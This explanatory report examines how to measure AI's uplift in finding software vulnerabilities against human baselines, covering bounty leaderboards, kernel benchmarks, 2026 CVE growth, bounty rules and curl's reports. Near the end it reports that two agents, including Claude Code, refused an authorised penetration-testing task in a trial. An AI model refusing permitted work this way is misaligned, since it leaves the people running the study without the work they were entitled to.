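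In 2024, the founder of the company XBOW reported that its system matched a leading human tester on 104 purpose-built tasks (de Moor, 2024, *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*). In June 2025, the system reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard, ahead of thousands of human hunters. Bounty programmes were a harder test because the companies judged the reports and nobody had planted the bugs.

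XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives these outcomes for the nearly 1,060 reports the system submitted:

- **Fixed:** 130
- **Accepted but not fixed:** 303
- **Duplicates of earlier reports:** 208
- **Informative, which usually means that no fix is needed:** 209
- **Not applicable:** 36
- **Awaiting a decision:** 158

Companies had therefore reached a verdict on 886 reports. Of these, 641 (72%) were genuine if duplicates are counted as genuine, and 433 (49%) if they are not. XBOW also writes that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

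Nearly a third of the genuine bugs (208 of 641) were duplicates of earlier reports, so XBOW's uplift over the status-quo baseline was at most 433 bugs. It was probably lower, since people would have found some of those later.

The leaderboard ranks hunters by reputation points, which they earn for each accepted report, so it rewards volume. Suppose a person searches 10 websites with 10 bugs each and finds 6 in each, or 60 in total. An AI system searches 1,000 such websites and finds 1 in each, or 1,000 in total. The system would easily win on volume, even though it missed 90% of the bugs on the sites it searched and the person missed only 40%. These numbers are invented, but XBOW did search on a scale that no individual could match. It also built software to rank possible targets by how promising they looked.

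HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*. HackerOne has since ranked companies separately from individuals. According to *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, XBOW never claimed to lead in earnings. De Moor told CyberScoop that the system had earned less from bounties than it cost to run. Finding those bugs with XBOW may therefore have cost more at that time than the bounties suggest, though many payments were still pending.

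### The trouble with a list of known bugs

Most benchmarks avoid the problem of unequal targets by giving every AI system the same tasks. In 2025, BountyBench tested ten agents on detecting, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities in the same set of real systems. It measured success in dollars by adding up the bounties for the tasks each agent solved. Late that year, Lin and colleagues wrote that leading models still scored around 50% or less on BountyBench's detection task.

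SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* shows GPT-5.4 solving tasks worth $486,000 out of a possible $1,540,750, much larger sums than in earlier tests. Five of the solved tasks carried a $55,000 bounty each, and each cost between $1.87 and $17.99 in model use. Someone had already found each bug, and a bounty reflects the harm a bug could do more than the work of finding it, so the gap between bounty and model cost doesn't show how much search work the model did.

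Scoring a system against a list of known bugs measures how many of them it rediscovers. Suppose a program has 50 known bugs. One system finds 20 of them and nothing else, while another finds 10 of them and 40 new ones. The first scores 40% and the second 20%, although the second found two and a half times as many bugs.

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for broken security rules instead of particular bugs, using 495 automatic checks across 13 Android apps. One app, Home Assistant, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so only the app itself should be able to report the phone's location. The check compares the recorded location before and after an attack, and the attack counts if it changed the location, whichever bug made that possible. One of the tested agents broke this rule through a bug that nobody had reported.

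Building and running the benchmark revealed 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, of which maintainers have confirmed 12. Agents would have received no credit for any of them if they had been scored against a list of known bugs. The checks can still miss bugs, because they detect only violations of rules that the researchers thought to write down. Zhang and colleagues chose those rules partly on the basis of trial runs by AI agents, so the rules may favour the kinds of bug that agents tend to find.

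### Open-ended search in the Windows kernel

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested how many bugs models could find in 12 components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, with no hints about where to look. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs with tools for reading and debugging them. For each bug, a model had to supply a test that crashes Windows and explain the cause. An automated judge reran the crashes on fresh machines and merged reports when a single small repair would fix the bugs they described.

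Seven models each received 3 million output tokens (including reasoning) per component, which took about a day on average.

| Model | Unique bugs | Found in the last third of the budget | Cost per bug | Estimated bounties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | $37 | $296,500 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | $175 | $160,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | $165 | $57,500 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 2 | $11 | $68,000 |
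| Kimi K3 | 15 | 8 | $165 | $30,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 | $386 | $38,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $23 | $11,000 |
| Total | 248 | 73 | $105 | $661,000 |

The total of 248 counts a bug once for each model that found it. At least 140 of the bugs were distinct, because GPT-6 Sol alone found 70 that no longer caused a crash in the September 2026 version of Windows, and all the models together found 70 distinct bugs that still did. The cost per distinct bug was therefore between $105 and $186.

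The same number of tokens cost $9,788 for Claude Opus 5 and only $208 for DeepSeek, so the ranking might change if every model had the same amount of money. DeepSeek was the cheapest per bug, but it found 10 bugs in the first third of its budget, 7 in the second and 2 in the last, so letting it run longer might not have brought it close to GPT-6 Sol.

The results also show that a short test can be a poor predictor of a longer one. Grok found 18, 6 and 1 bugs in successive thirds. Applied to the first two numbers, the formula for two successive searches gives a total of 18² ÷ (18 − 6), or 27, which is close to the 25 it eventually found. That total covers only the bugs Grok could reach, since GPT-6 Sol found more than four times as many in the same software. GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and 43 bugs in successive thirds. From its first two numbers, the formula gives a total of about 90 and predicts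 only 9 or 10 bugs in the last third.

Each model searched each component only once, so some of these differences may be chance. Kim and colleagues repeated the search with GPT-6 Sol at two-thirds of the budget, and its totals varied by up to 21% of their average. Tools made a bigger difference, as GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer bugs without its main tool for translating compiled programs into a more readable form. Any comparison with people would have to give those people equally good tools.

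### What other searchers found in Windows

No people took part in the Windows benchmark, so it compares models only with one another, but Microsoft's later security updates give some idea of what others were finding. Kim and colleagues tested the December 2025 version of Windows and identified 228 vulnerabilities in it that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. The models' finds matched 58 of these fixes, and all seven models missed the other 170. A benchmark that used the 228 fixes as its answer key would have given the models a combined score of 25% and ignored every bug that Microsoft hadn't fixed yet.

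Conversely, 70 of GPT-6 Sol's 116 bugs stopped causing a crash within those nine months. Other searchers had most likely found many of them. If so, the rediscovery rate was far above the 15% to 20% a year that Herr and colleagues estimated in 2017, and counting all 116 as uplift would seriously exaggerate what AI added. The true rate is uncertain because some updates block a crash without repairing the flaw behind it, and because GPT-6 Sol may have learned of up to five of the fixes in training. The other searchers may also have used AI, so 70 is a rough upper limit on how many of these bugs people would have found without AI.

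### What the estimated bounties can stand for

The $661,000 bounty estimate weights bugs by severity. Kim and colleagues gave each bug the maximum general award that Microsoft's programme offers for its type, from $500 for a simple crash to $8,000 for a bug that gives an ordinary user greater privileges. On this measure, DeepSeek's 19 bugs are worth more than Grok's 25 because a larger share of DeepSeek's were severe.

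The sum overstates what Microsoft would have paid, because it would have paid for each bug only once, however many models found it, and often less than the maximum. The models cost $26,000, about a twenty-fifth of the estimated bounties, but this ratio doesn't show how their cost compares with that of human researchers, because a bounty is the price paid for a bug rather than the cost of finding it.

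### What a valid bug costs

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use "bugonomics" for the study of what it costs to find, prove and fix bugs, and what the results are worth. They object to dividing an AI system's model fees by the number of reports it produces. Their basic formula is:

Cost per valid finding = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are valid)

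The cost of generating reports has to include the runs that found nothing. Anthropic's successful OpenBSD run cost under $50, but all the runs together cost almost $20,000. The cost should also include building the system. The Windows benchmark needed 31,200 lines of Python code, and its figure of $105 per bug excludes the work of writing that code, the virtual machines and the judge.

Checking bug reports can cost as much as searching for bugs. Pesoli and colleagues illustrate this with Anthropic's first Firefox search, which produced 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities. They assume that an expert who costs $100 to $250 an hour needs half an hour to two hours per report. Checking would then add $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. They also assume model and software costs of $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per vulnerability. Neither Anthropic nor Mozilla published the real costs.

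In the trial by Yu and colleagues, AI's cost advantage shrinks when the cost of checking submissions is included. Participants with AI submitted 411 findings, of which reviewers accepted 306. Those without AI submitted 139, of which reviewers accepted about 112. Counting only pay and model fees, each accepted finding cost about $10 with AI and $27 without. If checking each submission cost $50, the low end of the range that Pesoli and colleagues assume, each accepted finding would cost about $77 with AI and $89 without. AI would still be cheaper, but by 13% instead of 62%.

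Whoever receives the reports has to check them. Elastic, a software company that runs a bounty programme, says that AI-generated reports rose sharply in the first half of 2026 and that its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close without action. Automated checking would reduce this work, as it did in the Windows benchmark, where people corrected only 10 of the automated judge's 334 verdicts.

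### The human side of the account

A fair account has to treat human search the same way. The two trials paid people for their time whether or not they found anything, so the cost already includes unsuccessful hours. Bounties usually pay nothing to hunters who find no bugs or who report a bug second. Pesoli and colleagues point out that even a specialist team can spend months without finding a suitable bug.

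In the invented example below, an AI system submits 100 reports, of which 40 are valid and new. Hunters submit 60, of which 20 are valid and new. Checking each report costs $100. The hunters spend 1,600 hours, including unsuccessful searches, and their time is worth $50 an hour.

| Invented example | AI system | Bounty hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees, including failed runs | $4,000 | – |
| Setup | $6,000 | – |
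| Checking all reports | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Bounties | – | $20,000 |
| Value of hunters' time | – | $80,000 |
| Fees or bounties per new bug | $100 | $1,000 |
| Vendor's cost per new bug | $500 | $1,300 |
| Total cost to everyone per new bug | $500 | $4,300 |

The last row counts the hunters' time instead of the bounties, since a bounty only moves money from the vendor to a hunter. Human search costs 10 times as much as the AI system if an evaluator compares fees with bounties, 2.6 times as much for the vendor, and 8.6 times as much overall. The vendor's cost is the relevant figure for deciding what to buy, but judging whether AI searches more efficiently than people requires the total cost, including the unpaid hours.

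Duplicates should be counted on both sides of the comparison because they add to the cost of searching and checking but not to the number of new bugs. If the vendor already knew about 10 of the AI system's 40 bugs, the system's cost per new bug would rise from $500 to $667.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The largest search with a published cost is OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel in October 2026. It found 948 distinct vulnerabilities for $1,213,430 in model fees, or about $1,280 each, according to Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. The fees seem to cover the whole run, including unsuccessful attempts, but not earlier runs or the people who built the system or reviewed its results. The $1,280 isn't comparable with the $105 per bug for Windows, because OpenAI required much stronger proof that each bug was serious.

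OpenAI didn't pay people to search the same code, so the run has no equal-effort baseline. At the invented rates used earlier, $10,000 to $40,000 per researcher-month, the same money would pay for 30 to 121 researcher-months. To match the AI system, people would have had to find 8 to 31 serious vulnerabilities per researcher-month.

For comparison, Willy Tarreau recalled that the Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024, or roughly 9 to 13 a month. One researcher would therefore have had to find between about as many bugs as everyone who wrote to the list combined and three times as many. This makes it likely that the AI system was much cheaper than people would have been, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody recorded how many hours those people had spent searching, and a well-paid team working full time might have found far more than occasional volunteers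 did.

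## How much of the 2026 surge in vulnerability reports can be credited to AI?

Public vulnerability records cover far more software than any single AI search. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. At October's pace, the year would end with about 124,000 records, slightly above the range that FIRST forecast in February.

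Google's analysts found a similar rise, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Google's January figure is 17% higher than Lbath and colleagues' figure, so the size of the surge depends partly on what one counts.

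AI systems became much better at finding bugs over the same months. But few records name the tool that found the bug, and other things changed too.

### Where the extra records came from

Lbath and colleagues found an increase in every class of vulnerability and at about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue CVE records. However, two thirds of the total increase came from six of these organisations: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. A change in how a few organisations search for vulnerabilities, or in what they record, could therefore explain much of the surge.

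Vendors and open-source projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025, that number never grew more than 1.3-fold in a year. Third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, issued only 1.6 times as many, although their records had been growing faster than vendors' since 2022. Lbath and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far, since they already had access to their own code. Alternatively, vendors may have begun publishing records for bugs they used to fix quietly, which would produce the same pattern without any extra discovery.

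The bugs in the new records are also more serious. The share rated high or critical in severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. This share was already rising before the surge. Among a fixed set of issuers, it was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in 2026. If it had kept rising by 4 points a year, it would have reached 50% in 2026, so about 7 points of that year's 11-point rise exceed the earlier trend.

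Records that name an AI system as the finder were about as likely to have a high or critical rating as other records from the same issuers. This could mean that AI also found many of the bugs in the other records, or that something else made both groups more severe. However, Google's analysts found that AI-discovered flaws more often let an attacker run code on a machine remotely (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Finders may be more inclined to mention AI when it has found something impressive, which would exaggerate this difference.

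Records of severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase followed the rise in records of all kinds, though old bugs' share of the records with a known age also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most bugs in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of those elsewhere, so the result may not hold for most software.

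Many of the finders were new. The records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People and organisations with no earlier credit since 2018 received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. The number of records that name a finder rose 2.1-fold. If credits rose at the same rate, credits to newcomers nearly tripled, while credits to established finders grew by about 30%. Some newcomers may be experienced people using a new name, and only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder.

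### A floor and a ceiling

Lbath and colleagues found 2,290 records from January to October 2026 that attribute the discovery to an AI system, compared with 268 from 2025. The 2026 records make up 2.6% of the total for those months, which is a rough lower bound on the share of recorded bugs found with AI. The bound is rough because the count includes records that name only the operator of an AI system, who may sometimes have found the bug by other means.

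The true share is almost certainly higher, because most records name no finder and finders don't have to mention their tools. Many AI findings also have no record yet. When the company VulnCheck reviewed the first half of 2026, only 126 of Anthropic's more than 23,000 Project Glasswing findings had led to published CVE records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

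Assuming that AI caused all growth above the normal rate before 2026 gives a rough upper limit on its contribution to the surge. The limit depends on which growth rate counts as normal. In the table, 30% is the fastest annual growth in vendors' own records from 2019 to 2025, and 20% is an arbitrary value in between.

| Assumed growth without AI | Expected records, January to October 2026 | Excess | Excess as a share of all records |
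|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39,638 | 50,111 | 56% |
| 20% | 47,566 | 42,183 | 47% |
| 30% | 51,529 | 38,220 | 43% |

For October alone, the excess over the average month of 2025 is 77% with no growth and 70% with growth of 30%.

The 2.6% floor and the 56% ceiling measure different things, so they can't be read as a range for AI's share. The floor counts bugs that people found with AI, including some they would have found anyway. The ceiling counts extra records, which is closer to uplift over the status-quo baseline. Suppose hunters report 100 bugs a month without AI and 150 once they all use it. All 150 are then found with AI, but only 50 of them, a third, are extra.

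The ceiling on AI's uplift could also be wrong. It is too high if vendors started recording bugs they used to fix quietly, or if publicity drew in people who don't use AI. It is too low if, without AI, people would have found fewer bugs in 2026 than in 2025, for example because bounty programmes closed. The 2025 count also includes bugs that people found with AI, so it is not an AI-free baseline.

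The share of records that name an AI system stayed between 2.4% and 2.8% in every quarter of 2026, which is surprising if AI caused most of the surge. AI had probably added little by January, when the monthly total was only about 9% above the 2025 average. By October, the total was more than four times that average. If AI found most of the additional bugs, its true share must have risen steeply, and finders must have become much less likely to mention it. Otherwise, bugs found without AI increased about as fast as bugs found with it. The first explanation seems more likely, because nothing else that happened in 2026 could easily have quadrupled the number of bugs people find unaided, but the records aren't enough to confirm it.

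### Comparing issuers with early and late access

An evaluator could narrow the range by comparing issuers that got a strong AI system early with similar issuers that got it later. Publicity and better public AI tools should affect both groups, so any extra growth in the early group's reports is evidence of what early access added.

In an invented example, each group published 1,000 records in the six months before the early group received the system. In the next six months, the early group published 3,000 and the late group 1,800.

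- **Floor:** If the early group would otherwise have grown like the late one, it would have published 1,800 records. Early access therefore added 1,200, or 40% of its 3,000 records. AI as a whole probably added more, because the late group also used public AI tools.
- **Ceiling:** The early group published 2,000 more records than before. If its own files show that 300 of them describe flaws it used to fix without a record, AI added at most 1,700, or 57%, assuming that people would not have found fewer bugs than before.

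The range for the early group is then 40% to 57%. Without the late group and the files, the evaluator would know only that AI added at most 67%.

Chrome's vulnerability records rose by 563%, and Google has confirmed that it takes part in Project Glasswing. VulnCheck suspects that AI tools caused the increase but found no confirmation of which tools Google used. The Next Web reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July 2026 update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month and credited AI. These examples don't establish an effect of early access, because they are the most striking increases and have no comparison group.

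Comparing vendors with third parties is a poor substitute for comparing early and late groups. Vendors' records grew 2.8-fold and third parties' grew 1.6-fold, so 43% of vendors' 2026 records are beyond what they would have had at the third parties' growth rate ((2.8 − 1.6) ÷ 2.8). But third parties also used AI, and their records had followed a different trend for years.

A proper comparison would be difficult because the firms with early access to Mythos Preview are large, with more code and more staff to search it than most other issuers. Mosk also estimates that outside hunters moved from those firms' code to other vendors' code, which would raise the late-access group's count and hide part of the effect.

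The third difficulty is the delay between discovery and publication. At the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that coordinates disclosure, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016, according to Lbath and colleagues. Chrome's median time to fix outside reports was 36 to 45 days in 2026. Bugs that a model found in April might therefore appear in one issuer's records by early June and in another's only in August. An evaluator comparing the two in June would wrongly conclude that the slower issuer had gained little from AI.

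### How AI changes the human baseline

It has become hard to observe people searching for bugs without AI. Daniel Stenberg of the curl project writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every security report to the project now involves AI to some degree. Reporters rarely say which tool they used, but Stenberg infers the use of AI from the reports' wording and from very detailed duplicates.

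AI also changes who searches for bugs. Vulnerability reports across GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, quadrupled between January and March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people reporting more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). Reports per person therefore less than doubled, and much of the increase came from additional people, some of whom would not have searched without AI.

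Publicity also draws attention to particular code. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities and their fixes, an "army of AI-using researchers" feeds them to models to look for similar mistakes. Those researchers choose their targets based on earlier finds, some of which came from AI.

The number of bugs that hunters reported in 2026 therefore partly reflects their use of AI. In a hypothetical example, a vendor's AI system finds 300 bugs in a program in 2026, and outside hunters, most of them using AI, find another 150. If the hunters would have found the same 150 without the vendor's system, that system added 300. If hunters without any AI would have found only 80, AI as a whole added 370. An evaluator who uses the hunters' 150 as the baseline without AI understates AI's total contribution by 70.

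A count from 2024 reflects much less AI use but is out of date. Developers have since changed the code, people have found and fixed many of the easier bugs, and some programmes have changed their rewards. Lbath and colleagues also found that AI agents were already discovering new vulnerabilities in 2024, so even that year was not entirely free of AI.

### New rules for bounty programmes

Bounty programmes also changed their rules in response to AI, mainly to stop people from submitting large numbers of worthless reports. Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, describe several new rules:

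- **GitHub:** From May 2026, reporters must supply a working demonstration of each bug.
- **Bugcrowd:** From March 2026, people who mass-submit weak reports in the hope of payment face permanent bans.
- **Immunefi:** Newcomers can submit one report every 24 hours until they earn their first payment.
- **Cantina:** Reporters pay a deposit and lose it if the report is spam.
- **Node.js, on HackerOne:** Newcomers without a track record can't submit reports at all.

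These rules can discourage good hunters as well as bad ones. For example, the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed some of the reports without payment because GitGuardian had not proved that an attacker could use the keys. Proving this would have required attacking a system.

Oyama and colleagues built a model of this trade-off. Skilled hunters and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. A hunter joins only if the expected gain from searching covers the cost of taking part, which includes the effort of meeting the platform's rules. Stricter rules raise that cost for hunters but not for attackers, who never use the platform. The vendor's cost is:

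Damage from bugs that attackers find first + bounties + β × hunters' total search effort

The last term is the cost of reviewing reports, and β sets how much review work each unit of search effort creates. In the table, the vendor keeps the bounty fixed while the rules become stricter. The total search effort follows from the costs Oyama and colleagues give for different values of β. All amounts are in the model's units.

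| Result in the model | Looser rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of skilled hunters | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Hunters' total search effort | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Vendor's cost if reviewing is free (β = 0) | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| Vendor's cost if β = 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 |

Stricter rules drive away two thirds of the hunters. Those who remain each search about 17% harder because they have fewer rivals, but total effort still falls by 60%. The vendor saves on reviews and bounties but suffers more attacks. In these calculations, stricter rules become worthwhile once β exceeds about 0.21.

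The numbers come from assumptions, not measured behaviour, so they can't predict how far real effort fell in 2026. But they show why an evaluator should record when the rules changed. If hunters submit fewer reports after a platform tightens its rules, an AI system's share of the bugs found will rise even if the system has not improved. Some of the missing reports would have been spam, but some would have described real bugs.

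### What happened at curl

The curl project publishes unusually detailed accounts of its security reports, and its experience shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Stenberg complained throughout 2025 about worthless AI-generated reports, but AI was also finding real bugs in curl. He wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 13 December 2025 that all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools.

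On 1 February 2026, curl ended its bounty and moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell, but Stenberg gave the change of platform as one possible reason in an email of 12 February. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. In an email of 11 April, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate.

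The share of reports that were confirmed also rose. The table combines the figures in *High-Quality Chaos* with an estimate from Lbath and colleagues that about 5% of curl's 2025 reports were valid. It sets the number of reports in 2025 to 100.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed share | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Under 50 | About 15% | Under 8 |
| 2025 | 100 | About 5% | 5 |
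| Spring 2026 | About 200 | 15% to 16% | About 31 |

Compared with 2025, the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities rose about sixfold. Compared with 2024, it at least quadrupled.

The end of curl's bounty could explain part of the improvement in quality, because people could no longer hope to be paid for worthless reports. Better AI tools, which arrived over the same few months, could also explain it. The higher volume is harder to attribute to the end of the bounty, since losing a reward should discourage reports. At Google's measured elasticity, removing the whole reward would cut reports by about a fifth, although a reward cut that large is far outside the range of the Google data. If curl's hunters responded the same way, the other causes would have had to multiply reports by about 2.5 to produce the doubling.

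Evidence from other projects also points to AI. Stenberg asked other open-source developers on social media whether they saw the same trend, and people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they did. These projects probably had not all just ended a bounty. Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and developers who were receiving a lot of reports were probably more likely to reply.

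The increase continued through the year. In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by mid-November the project had confirmed 81. The October release alone fixed 22, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The bugs did not seem to be running out. *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) reasons that if AI tools had found most of the old vulnerabilities, new finds would mostly be in recent code and the average age of curl's vulnerabilities would drop. The average age had not dropped by the end of April.

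Later changes make curl's figures harder to compare over time. From 26 October, the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public on GitHub, so that more people could help assess them. It also began to raise the standard for calling a minor problem a vulnerability. A bug that counted as a confirmed vulnerability in April might count as an ordinary bug in November.

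On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the verdicts:

- **Vulnerabilities:** 5
- **Ordinary bugs:** 36
- **Not bugs at all:** 3
- **Completely wrong:** 1

Curl confirmed 11% of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, which was below its average for the year, although 41 identified a real problem. Stenberg attributes the low share to the scanner's tendency to label ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, and partly to curl's stricter standard. The same service had found the most serious flaw in the October release, so this batch alone is a poor measure of what it can find.

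Stenberg thinks that if curl had not signed up, someone else with a capable AI model would probably have found and reported the same problems. If he is right, the scanner added almost nothing to what other AI users would have found, though people without AI might have missed all five vulnerabilities.

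## How should an evaluator build and report the baseline?

Nobody knows whether people without AI would have found curl's five vulnerabilities, because nobody hired any to look. An evaluator who wants a reliable baseline usually has to pay people to search without AI.

Researchers often describe human baselines too briefly for readers to judge them. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated how long people had to answer. Research on bug finding has similar weaknesses. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) found problems in all 32 fuzzing evaluations it reviewed. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) examined 150 papers and found that many still ignored advice on statistical tests.

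### Before anyone searches

The evaluator should first write down the decision that the result will inform, because that decision determines which baseline to use. A vendor choosing between AI and human search needs the equal-effort baseline, while someone forecasting how many more bugs will be found needs the status-quo baseline.

The decision also determines whom to recruit. The vendor needs to know what professional bug hunters would find. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, which would suit a study of what AI lets untrained people do. In an equal-effort comparison, most of those adults would find nothing, so almost any AI system would look good by comparison.

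Next, the evaluator lists the programs that the decision concerns, groups them by how much people have already searched them for bugs, and draws targets at random from each group. Someone who won't take part in the search should do the grouping before it starts, using evidence such as audits and who has found bugs in each program. Anyone who groups the programs afterwards may be tempted to call one neglected because the AI found many bugs in it.

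An experiment with human bug hunters shows how much the choice of targets matters. In November 2019, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, split 12 staff of US Cyber Command into two teams to look for bugs in OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. Each team spent one week on two assigned programs and another week on programs it chose freely from about 1,000. The researchers then ran each of the teams' fuzzing set-ups three times. The set-ups for the assigned programs found 2 to 4 bugs per run, compared with 23 to 49 for the chosen programs.

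On average, the same people found about 11 times as many bugs when they could choose their targets. Nosco and colleagues acknowledge that the larger pool had more bugs to find. An AI system free to choose among 1,000 programs would have the same advantage over people assigned to two.

The evaluator should publish the plan before the search begins, including the main measure and the rule for merging duplicates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes this among its 33 recommendations for trials that measure how AI affects human performance. It also recommends treating a new effect as established only if p is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. Nobody has tested whether following all 33 recommendations improves studies, but many come from fields with long experience of trials, such as medicine.

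### Running the search

People and the AI system should receive the same frozen copy of the code, the same instructions, the same total budget, and the same access to debuggers, fuzzers and documentation.

People need time to prepare, since an AI system may already know the relevant field from its training. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts at designing machine-learning experiments, paid each of its 24 experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best result became the baseline. This demanding standard is fair only if the AI system also gets several attempts. If two equally good people each find 6 bugs on average, the higher of their two counts will average about 7.4 through luck alone.

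Pay should be high enough to attract good hunters and give them a reason to keep searching. A professional hourly rate with a bonus for each valid bug would do both. In two pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), people solved maths problems with and without a bonus for correct answers. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, though usually only slightly. Pay may matter more in bug finding, because a subtle bug takes days of persistence to find.

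People willing to work without AI are also becoming hard to find. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 57 software developers proposed tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. It concluded that its results did not reliably show how much AI helps.

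Assigning fixed targets would stop bug hunters from holding back targets they expect to be tedious. Shorter trials and higher pay, both of which METR suggests, would make people less likely to refuse to take part. The evaluator should still report how many refused, since those who remain may be less skilled or less familiar with current tools.

People who agree to avoid AI can also use it by accident. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of people reproducing scientific results, the group without AI could use forums and documentation but not chatbots. They had to add a code to every Google search to turn off its AI summaries. For a bug search, the evaluator could supply computers that block AI services and record the screen.

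Logs should include unsuccessful work, but time spent typing is a poor measure of effort. Lin and colleagues recorded how long each of ten penetration testers spent actively typing and found no relationship with success. Some testers started automated scans and came back later for the results.

AI systems may not use their whole budget either. In the same trial, one agent stopped in under 20 minutes and another in just under two hours, while the people worked for about ten hours. Three others found nothing because two, including Claude Code, refused the task and the third stalled early. Lin and colleagues built their own agent on some of the same models and had no refusals. A low score can therefore come from the software around a model, so the evaluator should test the set-up on practice targets first.

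### Judging the reports

The judges shouldn't know who wrote each report. AI-written reports are often easy to recognise even without names, so someone outside the judging panel should rewrite every report in a standard form that gives the bug's location, its cause and the steps to reproduce it. Two judges should then assess each report independently, and the evaluator should publish how often they agreed.

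All searchers need to know in advance what counts as proof. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describes a planted bug that crashed a program only on the second attempt. The contest's organisers ran each test 100 times, but some AI systems ran theirs once, got no crash and discarded a valid find.

The rule for merging duplicates can change the result just as much. In the same contest, five planted bugs lay in a single function and differed only by line number. A system that found them all could get credit for one bug or five, depending on the rule. Some automated rules merge crashes when the last three steps before the failure match. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) calls this unreliable, since different bugs can share those steps and a single bug can produce different steps. A safer rule is to merge two findings when one small repair would fix both.

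The evaluator should keep failed runs in the main result and also show the result without them. A vendor that buys an unreliable system has to deal with its failures, but those failures reveal little about the underlying model. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that stability explained most of the gap between teams' scores in the contest. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled two of the leading systems. If someone in the group without AI secretly uses a chatbot, the main analysis should still count that person in their randomly assigned group. Otherwise the two groups may no longer be comparable.

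### Choosing a design

The simplest equal-effort design has people and the AI system search separate copies of every target. Other designs are cheaper or answer different questions.

| Design | What it can identify | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assign each target at random to AI, paid people or nobody | Uplift over both the equal-effort and status-quo baselines | Outside hunters move between targets, or a few programs contain most of the bugs |
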